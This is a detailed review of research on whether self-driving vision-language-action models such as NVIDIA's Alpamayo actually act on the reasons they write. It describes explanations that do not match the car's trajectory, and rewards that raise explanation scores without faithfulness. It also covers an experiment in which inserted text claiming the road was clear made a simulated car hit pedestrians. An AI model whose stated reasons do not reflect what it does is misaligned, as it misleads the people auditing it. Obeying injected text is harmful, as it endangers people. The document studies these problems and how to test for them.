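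To teach the model to write these sentences, NVIDIA prepared 700,000 labelled video segments. The procedure for human annotators is designed to avoid the faults of earlier data sets:

1. Select a clip in which the driver made a clear decision, and mark a moment that is usually half a second before the car began to respond.
2. Watch the two seconds before that moment and list what could have influenced the driver, such as a pedestrian or a red light.
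3. Watch the next six seconds and identify the driver's first decision, choosing at most one of seven options for speed and one of eight for steering.
4. Write a sentence that explains the decision using only the causes from step 2, plus the route or traffic rules where they matter.

A second annotator checks the label against rules, one of which is to prefer the immediate cause. For a car waiting behind others at a red light, that is the stopped car in front.

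NVIDIA aims to have human-verified labels for about a tenth of the data. Large models such as GPT-5 label the rest in similar steps, using the car's recorded trajectory as an extra input. GPT-5 also graded a sample of the labels by answering true-or-false questions, and its grades agreed with people's 92% of the time. The structured labels scored more than twice as high as free-form ones on causal relationships.

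These labels are more precise than earlier captions, but they still record an observer's judgement of why a human driver acted. The driver may have braked for something the annotator didn't notice. A model trained on the labels learns to write a reason that fits a human driver's action, but the model's own trajectory may depend on something else.

### How the text reaches the trajectory

The published version of Alpamayo-R1 contains a language model with 8.2 billion parameters and a smaller network called the action expert. The language model takes camera images and the car's recent motion as input and writes the reason for the car's action. The action expert then starts from random values for the car's acceleration and the curvature of its path and refines them in several steps. The result is a trajectory of 64 positions over 6.4 seconds.

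*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the action expert has access, at every layer, to everything the language model has stored about the images, the instructions, the car's motion and the text. When the model writes "slow down for the pedestrian", the action expert can use both the sentence and the image of the pedestrian. It learns during training how much weight to give each, and the design sets no minimum for the text. The action expert could ignore the sentence and still brake, so writing the reason first doesn't prove that the reason caused the braking.

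Training on written reasons seems to improve driving. *Alpamayo-R1* compares its model with a version trained only on trajectories. In difficult recorded scenes, each model predicted six trajectories, and the one closest to the human driver's path was on average 0.87 m away from it with written reasons and 0.99 m without them. In 75 difficult simulated scenarios, the car left the drivable area in 11% of runs with written reasons and 17% without them. Close encounters fell from 4% to 3%, a difference well within the margin of error.

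However, the compared models were trained differently. Training to write the sentences may have taught the better model more about traffic, without making it rely on the sentence it writes at a particular crossing.

### The consistency reward

After the model was trained on the labels, its sentences and trajectories often disagreed. In one example, the text correctly described stopping and then accelerating, but the planned trajectory stopped partway and never moved off again. NVIDIA's researchers addressed this with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several answers, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For one part of the score, another AI model compares the sentence with the label and grades it from 0 to 5. Another part, the consistency reward, depends on whether the sentence matches the trajectory. The rest of the score favours trajectories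 that are smooth, free of collisions and close to the human driver's path.

To calculate the consistency reward, software converts the trajectory into simple actions, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and identifies the manoeuvre described in the sentence. The reward is 1 if they match in both speed and steering. It is 0 if either differs or if the software can't identify a manoeuvre in the text.

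The paper tests combinations of these rewards on a small model with 0.5 billion parameters:

| Training | Sentence grade (0–5) | Consistency (0–1) | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Labels and sentence reward | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Labels, sentence and consistency rewards | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Labels and all rewards, including safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

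Rewarding only the sentence improved its grade but made it less likely to match the trajectory. A developer who looked only at the grades would have thought the explanations were getting better. The consistency reward largely corrected the mismatch, but at a score of 0.85, the sentence still doesn't match the trajectory in roughly one case in seven.

The consistency reward measures whether the stated manoeuvre matches the trajectory, not whether the stated reason is correct. If the car slows for a queue of traffic, "slow down for the pedestrian" and "slow down for the queue" both score 1. The sentence grade covers causes, but it is based on how well they match the label, not whatever produced the trajectory. Training could also raise the consistency score by making the sentence better at predicting a trajectory that depends only on the images.

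### Which published models received this training

NVIDIA renamed Alpamayo-R1 as Alpamayo 1 in January 2026. The paper describes reinforcement learning, but the published weights, the trained parameters that others can download, were trained without it. NVIDIA confirms this in *Alpamayo 1*, the notes that accompany the code. Manalu and colleagues also describe the model as trained only on labelled examples.

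| Published model | Weights released | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1, formerly Alpamayo-R1 | December 2025 | no |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | March 2026 | yes |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | August 2026 | yes |

The release dates come from NVIDIA's model cards, *Alpamayo 1* (2025), *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026) and *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026). NVIDIA confirms that it used reinforcement learning for the two later models in *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* (2026) and *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*. An audit of the published Alpamayo-R1 therefore can't show whether the consistency reward works. Comparing it with Alpamayo 1.5 is more informative, though that model also had about 3 million reasoning labels instead of 700,000.

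The model card for Alpamayo 1.5 repeats the paper's claim that reinforcement learning improved consistency by 37%, but that figure was measured on the small model, whose score rose from 0.62 to 0.85, and not on Alpamayo 1.5. The card still contains a reminder next to the claim to update the number for the 10-billion-parameter model.

### Other routes from text to trajectory

Other driving models also write text, but connect it to the trajectory differently. Manalu and colleagues describe three of them:

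| Model | How it produces the trajectory | How the text can affect it |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | continues the text with codes for short movements | as part of the sequence from which it predicts the codes |
| ORION | sends a planner one internal summary, called a planning token | only by changing that summary |
| OmniDrive | uses a planning component that does not take in the written reasoning | not at all |

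AutoVLA writes its reasoning and then chooses each movement from a fixed set of codes, much as a language model chooses the next word. The text comes before every movement, but the model can still use the images directly. ORION answers a series of questions about the scene, but its planner receives a planning token instead of the finished answers. A sentence about a pedestrian could therefore be correct and still have little influence on the plan. In OmniDrive, the text can't cause the trajectory, however well the two match. A passenger reading the screen couldn't tell these designs apart, and auditors have to edit the text or the images to find out how much the text affects the vehicle's movements.

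### Explanations from robots

Many robots plan with symbolic facts, such as "the door is open", and rules for when each action is possible. This makes it possible to answer "why this and not that?" by working out what the other choice would have involved. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that turns the user's question into an extra constraint, runs the planner again and compares the two plans.

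Suppose a one-armed robot has to put a cup in a dishwasher, and its user asks why it didn't pick up the cup first. The robot's plan is to open the door, pick up the cup and put it in. If it picked up the cup first, it would then have to put it down, open the door, pick it up again and put it in. The robot can answer that picking up the cup first would take five steps instead of three, because it needs its hand free to open the door.

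The answer reflects the planner's preference, since the same planner produced both plans. It can also reveal a mistake in the planner's information. If the door was already open, the user can see that the reason is wrong. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017), Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues look for the smallest set of facts that would make the robot's plan seem best to the user. In this example, one fact about the robot's hand may be enough.

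A symbolic plan doesn't explain the movements within each step. If a learned model controls the arm, the plan can explain why the robot picked up the cup but not why it gripped the rim instead of the handle.

When a step fails, the user needs to know what to fix. "I could not pick up the cup" identifies the step but not the problem. *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2021) found that explanations helped non-experts most when they included the surroundings and the robot's earlier actions. For example, a robot might report that it found the cup but couldn't reach it because a box was in the way. The user can test this explanation by moving the box, although the robot may also have a fault that the explanation misses.

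Robots can also write reasoning before they move. *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zawalski, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trained a robot model to write its plan, its current subtask and the positions of objects before choosing an action. This raised its success rate by 28 percentage points on tasks involving unfamiliar situations. People could also correct the robot's behaviour by changing the written reasoning. These corrections are better evidence than the success rate that the reasoning influences the robot's actions, because they change the text while the trained model stays the same.

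### What developers claim

NVIDIA presents Alpamayo's explanations as a safety tool. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026) describes the model's driving decisions as "inspectable and auditable for safety validation". According to NVIDIA's *Which autonomous driving models can explain their decisions in natural language* (2026), the model's causal reasoning "improves safety auditing and builds trust in autonomous vehicle systems". In its announcement of Alpamayo 2 Super, NVIDIA writes that cars must make decisions in a way developers can "inspect, validate and trust".

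A developer can inspect the decisions by comparing the sentence with the trajectory and checking for contradictions. For example, if the text is "Nudge to the left to increase clearance from the construction cones", the trajectory should move left. But to find out whether the cones caused the movement, an auditor needs a test that changes the cones or the text. NVIDIA acknowledges in its paper that training on labelled reasons doesn't guarantee that the actions faithfully reflect the reasoning.

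A high score for reasoning doesn't show that a model's stated reasons led to the car's actions. On NVIDIA's benchmark for unusual driving situations, Alpamayo 2 Super scored 0.433 for its reasoning, while the general-purpose model GPT-5.5 scored 0.502. A model can evidently write better reasons about a driving scene without having produced the car's trajectory. Alpamayo 2 Super can also draw boxes around the objects it mentions, which makes it easier to check that a pedestrian is there but doesn't show that the car slowed because of her.

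The explanation may also come from a different model than the one driving the car, because Alpamayo serves as a teacher for the smaller models in vehicles. Suppose a smaller model brakes at a crossing and the teacher, given the same recording, generates "slow down for the pedestrian". At best, that sentence explains the teacher's output. The smaller model may have braked at the same moment for another reason, as with the equally accurate models that Spieker and colleagues compared.

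## Does the stated reason match what the machine did?

A driving model can write "slow down for the pedestrian", and the car can then slow, even if neither the sentence nor the pedestrian had anything to do with the braking. Researchers have tested several vision-language-action models for this. Their tests ask three different questions:

| Question | Test | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
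| Are the named objects there? | Compare the text with the objects in the scene | Whether those objects affected the trajectory |
| Does the trajectory carry out the stated manoeuvre? | Compare the text with the planned path | Whether the text helped to produce the path |
| Does changing the text or the scene change the trajectory? | Change one of them and run the model again | What happens in scenes nobody has tested |

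Only the counterfactual test, which changes the text or the scene, can reveal an influence.

### Measuring the gap between two trajectories

The usual measure of how far apart two trajectories are is the average displacement error:

ADE = (1/T) · Σ ‖p_t − q_t‖

Here p_t and q_t are the two positions at moment t, the bars stand for the distance between them, and T is the number of moments. If two trajectories are 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 2 m apart at four successive moments, the average displacement error is 0.75 m. A related measure, the final displacement error, is the distance at the last moment, which is 2 m in this example.

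Developers normally compare a model's trajectory with the path a human driver took. *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) measured an average error of 2.00 m for Alpamayo-R1 on 1,996 recorded scenes, compared with 6.32 m for a baseline that assumed the car would hold its speed and direction.

In a counterfactual test, the same model produces both trajectories, one before the change and one after. The distance between them measures how much the change affected the trajectory, not how well the car drives. It also doesn't account for consequences, so a trajectory that ends a metre further along an empty lane scores the same as one that ends a metre further into a crossing.

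### Are the named objects there?

Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026), in *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, audited Alpamayo-R1 on 100 recorded scenes, running the model three times on each. For 282 of the 300 outputs, they could compare the text with labelled obstacles. They searched the text for words such as "pedestrian" and calculated

entity score = (objects both named and present) / (all objects named, or present and relevant)

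If a scene contains a car in front, a pedestrian and a car in the next lane, and the text mentions only the car in front, the score is one third. The average score was 35.3%.

Omissions seem to account for most of this low score. Only 25 outputs, or 8.9%, named something that wasn't there, while 94 left out a pedestrian. Mayumu and colleagues describe these as "missed pedestrians", but leaving a pedestrian out of the text doesn't show that the model failed to detect them. NVIDIA trained the model to explain the cause of a decision in a sentence or two, not to list everything on the street. The audit counts any pedestrian within 30 m ahead or behind and 15 m to either side, so leaving out a person on the pavement behind the car can lower the score.

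Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, relied on human readers instead of keywords. They collected 150 statements from Alpamayo 1.5 in simulations built from real drives and judged whether each was supported by the camera images, safe to carry out and logically coherent. Fifty failed, and 43 of those made a claim the images didn't support. One cited a vehicle "directly ahead in our lane" that was in the next lane.

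Statements about following another vehicle were reliable in 40 of 52 cases, but statements about changing lanes were reliable in only 16 of 42. A driver might therefore trust the text more when the car is following traffic than when it is about to change lanes. These rates don't apply to ordinary driving, because the researchers chose the scenes for variety.

### Does the trajectory carry out the stated manoeuvre?

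Mayumu and colleagues also compared Alpamayo-R1's text with its planned trajectory. When the text stated that the vehicle would stop, the trajectory did not include a stop in 37.9% of cases. When the text stated that the vehicle would slow down, the trajectory did not slow it enough in 31% of cases.

The audit counts a trajectory as a stop only if the car is moving slower than 0.5 m/s at the end. Alpamayo-R1 plans 6.4 seconds ahead, but a car that brakes gently from 15 m/s at 2 m/s² needs 7.5 seconds to stop and would still be doing 2.2 m/s when the plan ends. Some of the 37.9% may therefore be stops that would have finished after the plan ended. The audit describes them as cases where the model "continues instead", which could overstate the danger.

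The audit's overall fidelity score of 42.5% is the mean of the 35.3% entity score and a 49.6% score for whether the trajectory matched the stated action. It therefore combines omissions from the text with mismatches between the text and the trajectory, and does not mean that 42.5% of the explanations were true. Neither score tests whether the text or the named object caused the action.

The human readers also found mismatches. Of the 100 statements that Yu and colleagues considered reliable, 26 came with a trajectory that didn't match the statement. Seven of those 26 trajectories were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. A mismatch can therefore be a sign of danger as well as a fault in the explanation.

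### Left, right and bends in the road

Manalu and colleagues, at the South Korean university KAIST, studied four models. In one test, they selected scenes where the model's text committed it to moving left or right, then checked which side the trajectory ended on:

| Model | Scenes from | Stated and actual sides agreed |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) |
| AutoVLA | PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 (89%) |
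| Alpamayo-R1 | PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) |

Both Alpamayo models did about as well as a coin toss. The median endpoints of Alpamayo 1.5's "left" and "right" trajectories were only 0.01 m apart, compared with 7.06 m for AutoVLA on DriveLM.

Bends in the road could account for some of this, though that is an inference from how the test works, not a finding of the study. Suppose a car doing 10 m/s nudges half a metre left around a parked truck while the road bends gently right, with a radius of 500 m. Over 6.4 seconds the car travels 64 m, and the bend alone carries it about 4 m to the right. The test would record a contradiction because the trajectory ends on the right, even though the car did what the text described. If the direction of bends is unrelated to which side obstacles are on, a model that always nudged as stated could still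 score close to half.

Over many scenes, however, left and right bends should roughly cancel out, so real, lasting nudges would leave about a metre between the midpoints. The 0.01 m gap is therefore some evidence of a genuine mismatch. But a car may have passed the truck and returned to the middle of its lane before the trajectory ends, and the test would not detect that nudge.

AutoVLA's much wider gap suggests that many of its statements concerned full turns, which a bend in the road is less likely to hide. The comparison may therefore partly reflect differences between turns and nudges, as well as between models. Mayumu and colleagues report that Alpamayo-R1's nudges matched its text every time, the opposite of the KAIST result for the same model. Their paper gives numerical criteria for stopping, slowing and turning but not for nudging, so it can't resolve the disagreement. A better test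 would measure movement relative to the lane, because, as Yu and colleagues warn, a curve can look like a lane change when a program has only coordinates.

### Changing the words

The main KAIST experiment tests whether the text influences the trajectory. The model first writes its reasoning about a scene. The researchers then replace the text, keep the images and all other inputs the same, and let the model produce a trajectory. They used five edits, shown here for the sentence "stop for the pedestrian":

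| Edit | Replacement |
|---|---|
| Delete | nothing |
| Filler | dots and line breaks of the same length |
| Swap | a decision from another scene, such as "speed up to follow the car ahead" |
| Rewrite | a different decision, such as "keep going past the pedestrian" |
| Negate | a fixed denial, such as "the path is clear, so there is no need to stop" |

A model may react to any change of wording, even a harmless one. The researchers therefore also gave it a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted the effect of that:

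effect of an edit = displacement after the edit − displacement after the paraphrase

If a rewrite that changed the meaning moved a trajectory by 0.9 m and a paraphrase moved it by 0.3 m, the effect of the changed meaning would be 0.6 m. An effect near zero means that changing the meaning moved the trajectory about as much as rewording did.

To judge whether an effect was large, they also blanked the cameras and measured how far the trajectory moved. The table gives average displacements in metres, with the paraphrase's effect already subtracted from the five edits:

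| Model and scenes | Delete | Filler | Swap | Rewrite | Negate | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 3.28 |

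For Alpamayo 1.5, rewriting the decision moved the trajectory 0.64 m more than paraphrasing it did. Blanking the cameras moved the trajectory 3.28 m, so the extra movement from rewriting was about 19% of the effect of blanking. This was the largest percentage for any change of meaning in any of the models. For ORION, rewriting the decision had no more effect than paraphrasing it.

AutoVLA and ORION reacted more when the text was missing or meaningless than when it described the wrong decision. They seem to need some text in the usual place, but its meaning matters little. A passenger who read ORION's reasoning would learn hardly anything about what determined how the car drove. Only Alpamayo 1.5 responded clearly to all three changes of meaning.

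The 19% doesn't measure the text's share of the decision, because how far a trajectory could move depends on the decision. Reversing a half-metre nudge would shift a car by a metre at most, so an average of 0.64 m would be a strong response. Changing "stop" to "keep going" should have a much bigger effect. At 10 m/s, a car that braked at 2 m/s² would stop after 25 m, while one that kept going would cover 64 m in 6.4 seconds. The reported averages combine decisions about speed and direction, so they can't show whether the text strongly affects the trajectory for nudges but has no effect for stops.

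Alpamayo 1.5's results also show why deleting the text isn't enough to test whether the model uses what it writes. A contradictory decision changed the trajectory, even though deleting the text had almost no effect. One explanation is that the text and the images usually favour the same action, so the images are enough when the text is missing, just as a red light is enough to stop the car when the pedestrian is erased.

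Edited text may also be a poor substitute for text the model would have written itself. *Thought Branches* (2025), a study of language models, reports that artificial edits to a model's reasoning generally produced small, unstable changes in behaviour, while having the model regenerate the text produced larger ones. A sentence that doesn't fit the scene might not affect a driving model's actions, even if those actions depend on the sentences it normally writes. A small effect in the KAIST test is therefore weaker evidence than a large one.

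### Close agreement without influence

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares how well a model's text matches its action with what happens when the text is replaced. The researchers, who work at Uber, tested ORION and the two Alpamayo models in the CARLA driving simulator. They first checked whether the text agreed with the car's intended change of speed, allowing some leeway for vague phrases such as "maintain speed".

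ORION appeared the most faithful. Its text and action agreed in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the scene and the distance to the hazard. Alpamayo-R1's agreement fell to 40% when the car was close to a crossing pedestrian, partly because the Alpamayo models slowed early and then kept writing that the car should slow down when it was already moving very slowly.

Replacing the text gave the opposite result. Nguyen and colleagues took a passage that ORION had written before braking and inserted it repeatedly during a drive on an empty road. They then shuffled its words, and finally replaced it with a single word, "depicts", repeated over and over:

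| Inserted text | Steps with a shorter planned path | Average change in distance planned for the next 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| ORION's own braking text | 81.9% | −0.44 m |
| The same words, shuffled | 81.4% | −0.43 m |
| "depicts", repeated | 90.4% | −0.85 m |

The text affected the trajectory regardless of what it meant. Another inserted text, an instruction for ORION to accelerate, made the car brake more. ORION's text and action usually agree because both depend on the same images. An auditor who only compared the text with the path would have given the best mark to the model whose driving depended least on what its explanations said.

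Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning of the inserted text. On an empty road, text about a pedestrian shortened the path planned for the next two seconds by 0.35 m, text about a car shortened it by 0.39 m, and an instruction to accelerate lengthened it by 0.08 m. The effect accumulated when the researchers inserted the text at every step and let the vehicle drive. After 5.9 seconds, the text about a car had reduced the distance travelled by 20 m.

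The researchers then put real obstacles in the simulated road and inserted text stating that the road was clear and the model should accelerate. The car always stopped without that text, but with it the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. It never hit a stopped car that blocked the lane.

An explanation that influences the car's action is more informative to a passenger, but if it is false, it can cause a crash. ORION's text has little influence on the action, so it is a poor explanation, but an error in it is also less likely to make the car act wrongly.

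These effects are probably larger than they would be on real roads. NVIDIA trained the Alpamayo models on real camera images, and unfamiliar simulator images may have made them rely more on the text. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the measured effects as upper limits. KAIST tested the models on real recordings, and the smaller effects it found are a better guide to driving in familiar conditions. Both studies found Alpamayo-R1 less responsive to its text than Alpamayo 1.5, so that difference is unlikely to come only from the simulator.

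### Removing the named object

If a model writes that it is moving right because of a stopped truck, a tester can also erase the truck from the image. Manalu and colleagues did this for 157 objects cited by Alpamayo 1.5, 164 cited by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 cited by AutoVLA. Each model then wrote new reasoning and planned a new trajectory from the edited images.

The models stopped mentioning the erased objects, so their text depended on what was in the images. But their trajectories didn't always follow the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because a stopped truck blocked the left side of its lane. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because a vehicle was entering from the right, but the trajectory barely changed.

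That example shows that a model can change its explanation without changing its plan. The study doesn't report how often this happened in the object-removal test. An unchanged trajectory is also ambiguous, because the new reason might be false or there might be a second reason for the car to take the same path.

### When the text and the trajectory change together

The main evidence that stated reasons are informative comes from NVIDIA's own researchers. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj damaged the camera images from 1,996 recorded scenes in eight ways, including random noise, fog, darkness and glare. This gave 15,968 pairs of clean and damaged runs of Alpamayo-R1. The text changed in about a third of them:

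| Stated reason after the damage | Pairs | Average change in trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 10,525 | 4.1 m |
| Changed | 5,443 | 21.8 m |

The trajectory moved 5.3 times as far when the text changed. The two distances can't be compared directly with KAIST's 0.64 m because they use a different scale. *Lost in Fog* defines the distance as the square root of the sum of the squared gaps at all 64 positions, so a constant gap of about 2.7 m would give 21.8 m, and a constant gap of about 0.5 m would give 4.1 m.

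The researchers changed the images but never edited the text, so this result can't show that the text changed the trajectory. Suppose fog hides a pedestrian from the model, and its text changes to "keep lane since the road is clear" while the planned braking disappears. The fog caused both changes. In scenes where the fog affects the model less, both the text and the trajectory stay much the same.

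The ratio of 5.3 could therefore arise even if editing the text, with the images left intact, had no effect on the trajectory. The weak effects in the KAIST test are compatible with the strong association in the NVIDIA test, because the KAIST test changes the text, while the NVIDIA test changes something that influences both the text and the trajectory.

*When and How Severely* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026), the NVIDIA researchers' follow-up, adds some support for this explanation. Among the texts that changed, the amount of rewording was unrelated to how far the trajectory moved. Depending on the manoeuvre, 56% to 78% of the changes kept the same stated action, and such rewording should have little effect on the trajectory if the text's meaning controls it. But the study measured rewording by counting shared words, so replacing only "left" with "right" would count as a small change even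 though it reverses the meaning.

*Lost in Fog* also intervenes on the text, by running the same model with its reasoning switched on and with it almost entirely suppressed. With reasoning, the model's average displacement error from the human driver's path was 11.8% lower. This is better evidence than the 5.3-times result that the text influences the model's path, because the images were the same in both conditions.

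It doesn't show that the text's meaning helped, though. The model could generate up to 512 tokens (words or parts of words) in one condition and only one in the other, and the extra processing may have helped whatever the tokens were. The KAIST results for Alpamayo-R1 are consistent with this. Compared with paraphrasing the model's text, deleting it moved the trajectory 0.22 m more, but replacing it with filler of the same length moved the trajectory only 0.03 m more.

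A change in the text can still be a useful warning, even if the text doesn't influence the trajectory. But when Mayumu and colleagues blurred and partly covered the front camera's image, in 38 of 265 runs the trajectory changed while the text stayed the same, so anyone watching only the text would have missed those changes. The audit calls a result "faithful" when the text and trajectory both change, but as with the fog, that shows only that both respond to the image.

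### Is the reasoning a by-product?

Song and colleagues propose a general explanation they call the reasoning-planning decoupling hypothesis. According to Manalu and colleagues, Song's team trained its own driving models with and without written reasoning, images and background information supplied as text. Planning stayed strong without the reasoning or the images but got worse without the background text. Song's team concluded that the reasoning is a "byproduct rather than a causal mediator".

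This can't show whether a finished model uses the reasons it writes, and neither can NVIDIA's comparison of models trained with and without written reasons. Manalu and colleagues therefore edited the text that finished models wrote.

Their results and those of Nguyen and colleagues fit the hypothesis well for ORION but not for Alpamayo 1.5, whose trajectory changed with the meaning of its text in both studies. The hypothesis therefore describes some driving models but not all.

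*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) examines the related question of whether models that understand the causes in a scene also plan better. The benchmark has 7,285 questions about recorded scenes and sorts visible things into three kinds. At a junction, a green light may be why the car is moving, a pedestrian on the kerb might become a reason to stop, and a parked car may be irrelevant. A model has to tell these apart and work out, for example, what the car would have done if the light had been red.

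The best of 13 models, the general-purpose Cosmos-Reason-2, answered 70.6% of questions correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing. Alpamayo 1.5, which has the same underlying language model, scored 36.9%, worse than guessing. Its low score may be partly due to how it formats answers, because the benchmark counts an answer as wrong if software can't read it as one of the permitted options.

The models' scores on the questions were almost unrelated to the accuracy of their trajectories, with a correlation of −0.1. Chembu and colleagues conclude that language and planning are "statistically decoupled". But with only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5, so a moderate relationship is still possible. Even so, a model's driving has to be tested separately from its reasoning, because individual models ranked very differently on the two measures.

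The benchmark also tests how models respond to imagined changes, such as a light turning red, by comparing their trajectories with 1,000 constructed reference paths. Some models hardly altered their plan, some swerved wildly, and others stopped regardless of the question. These failures could come from poor causal understanding or from difficulty following an unfamiliar kind of prompt. Each reference path is also only one acceptable response, since nobody can observe what the human driver would have done.

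Chembu and colleagues also replaced Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning with texts that called for conflicting actions, and its trajectory didn't change. This seems to contradict the KAIST and Uber results, but the experiment used a single scene. In the Uber tests, a false statement that the road was clear had no effect when a stopped car blocked the lane, but a disastrous effect when the obstacle was a pedestrian near the kerb. So the text's influence can vary greatly between scenes, and one scene can't establish that a model's written reasoning has no effect on its trajectory.

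### Which cars these results describe

All of these studies used models that researchers could run and alter. None tested the software of a commercial robotaxi fleet or a car on sale, and no comparable public audit of a production fleet seems to exist. Outsiders can read the message on a car's screen, but they can't replace the reasoning inside the car to test whether the car brakes differently.

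The test scenes were also recorded or simulated. In a recording, the next image is the same wherever the model plans to go, so small changes can't build up. In the Uber simulation, a change of 0.39 m over two seconds grew to 20 m after 5.9 seconds. KAIST's displacements may therefore be smaller than those a false reason could cause in a moving car, particularly if the model kept giving that reason.

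Language models did some of the judging. In the KAIST study, one model rewrote the reasoning and another classified the decisions. The Uber team used the majority vote of three language models, which agreed almost completely with people on 200 samples, so its labels are more trustworthy. Human judges have weaknesses too. In the study by Yu and colleagues, one person labelled most of the statements, and a second independently checked only ten of them.

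Even a thorough audit covers only the version tested. Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5 have nearly the same design, yet they responded differently to the same edits, and a smaller model derived from either could respond differently too.

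## Can a false explanation be prevented or caught before the machine acts?

Developers can reduce mismatches between text and trajectory by rewarding the model in training when the two agree, checking each new plan while the car is driving, or designing the planner so that the trajectory depends on the stated decision. These methods make it more likely that a car showing "slowing for a pedestrian" will slow, but none of them tests whether the pedestrian is the reason.

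### Training the text to fit the action

Alpamayo's consistency reward compares only the stated manoeuvre with the trajectory. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) extends the comparison to the whole chain from camera image to trajectory. The researchers first compared Alpamayo models from before and after reinforcement learning on 200 recorded scenes, and an annotator judged whether the models' explanations differed and whether each fitted the scene. Reinforcement learning often brought the trajectory closer to the recorded driver's path even when the explanation stayed much the same or got worse, so developers can't assume that better driving brings better explanations.

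The researchers' own driving model writes a scene description, a justification and a decision before it plans a trajectory. A second model, a critic called Pinocchio, estimates the probability that each of five pairs is consistent:

| Pair | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Image and description | The text describes a pedestrian, but the crossing is empty. |
| Description and justification | The pedestrian is walking away, but the justification is that she is about to cross. |
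| Justification and decision | The justification is to let her cross, but the decision is to keep speed. |
| Decision and trajectory | The decision is to slow down, but the trajectory speeds up. |
| Justification and trajectory | The justification is to let her cross, but the car slows too little to do so. |

To train Pinocchio, the researchers had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro label a large set of driving plans, some with deliberate contradictions. In a sample of 100, Gemini's labels matched those of the majority of four human annotators 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the pair. Pinocchio then learned to reproduce Gemini's labels and reached a balanced accuracy of 87% on plans outside its training data.

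During reinforcement learning, the driving model's reward is

reward = −ADE + ln c₁ + ln c₂ + ln c₃ + ln c₄ + ln c₅

plus a term for correctly formatted text. ADE is the average displacement error from the recorded driver's path, in metres, and each c is Pinocchio's probability for one pair. If all five probabilities are 0.9, the logarithms add up to about −0.5. If the trajectory fails to slow and the last two probabilities fall to 0.1, the sum drops to −4.9. The model loses as much reward as if its trajectory had moved another 4.4 m from the recorded path.

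Foutter and colleagues trained the model on about 100,000 American scenes and tested it on about 20,000 German ones:

| Training | Displacement error | All five pairs consistent | Image and description | Justification and trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples only | 6.12 m | 27.7% | 48.0% | 43.2% |
| Reward for trajectory accuracy | 4.17 m | 43.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Reward for text close to reference reasoning | 4.28 m | 57.5% | 76.9% | 64.8% |
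| Reward from Pinocchio | 4.32 m | 61.4% | 69.2% | 71.1% |

Rewarding accuracy alone gave the smallest error of these four, but more than half of the outputs still contained an inconsistency. It improved consistency by 16 percentage points, so driving and text are somewhat related. Pinocchio added another 18 points. The paper reports that this increased displacement error by about 5%, though its tables show increases of 3.7% in Germany and 3.0% in the United States.

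Gemini also judged these results, so part of the gain may come from the model learning what Gemini accepts. Pinocchio did worse than the reward for text that resembles the reference on the claim that a pedestrian is present.

The researchers also used Gemini to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. In one, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would yield to a cyclist but steered without slowing, while the model trained with Pinocchio braked. The Pinocchio model's text and trajectory were both appropriate to the hazard in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. That is a difference of about five scenes against three, which could easily be chance, though Foutter and colleagues describe it as a 1.6-fold improvement.

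### Passing every check for the wrong reason

A text that cites the pedestrian throughout can pass all five checks even if the car is braking for a queue of traffic beyond the crossing. The score is the same whichever cause produced the braking, as with Alpamayo's consistency reward.

Foutter and colleagues acknowledge this limit. A fully faithful model would pass all five checks, but a model can also pass them while computing its trajectory without using the text. They define faithfulness by what happens when someone changes the text. If "keep lane" is replaced with "turn right", the trajectory must turn right, and the model must not be able to recover the original plan from the camera images. They consider it impractical to train for this directly and reward consistency instead.

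Requiring the text to be consistent with the car's actions makes it a better forecast of what the car will do. A passenger can use that forecast, but she can't learn from it what the car would do if the queue weren't there.

### Checking each plan on the road

Even after training with Pinocchio, about 39% of outputs in the German test contained an inconsistency. A monitor in the car could look for the remaining mismatches. Yu and colleagues built several such monitors and tested them on the 100 statements from Alpamayo 1.5 that they had judged reliable. Of these statements, 26 came with a trajectory that didn't match.

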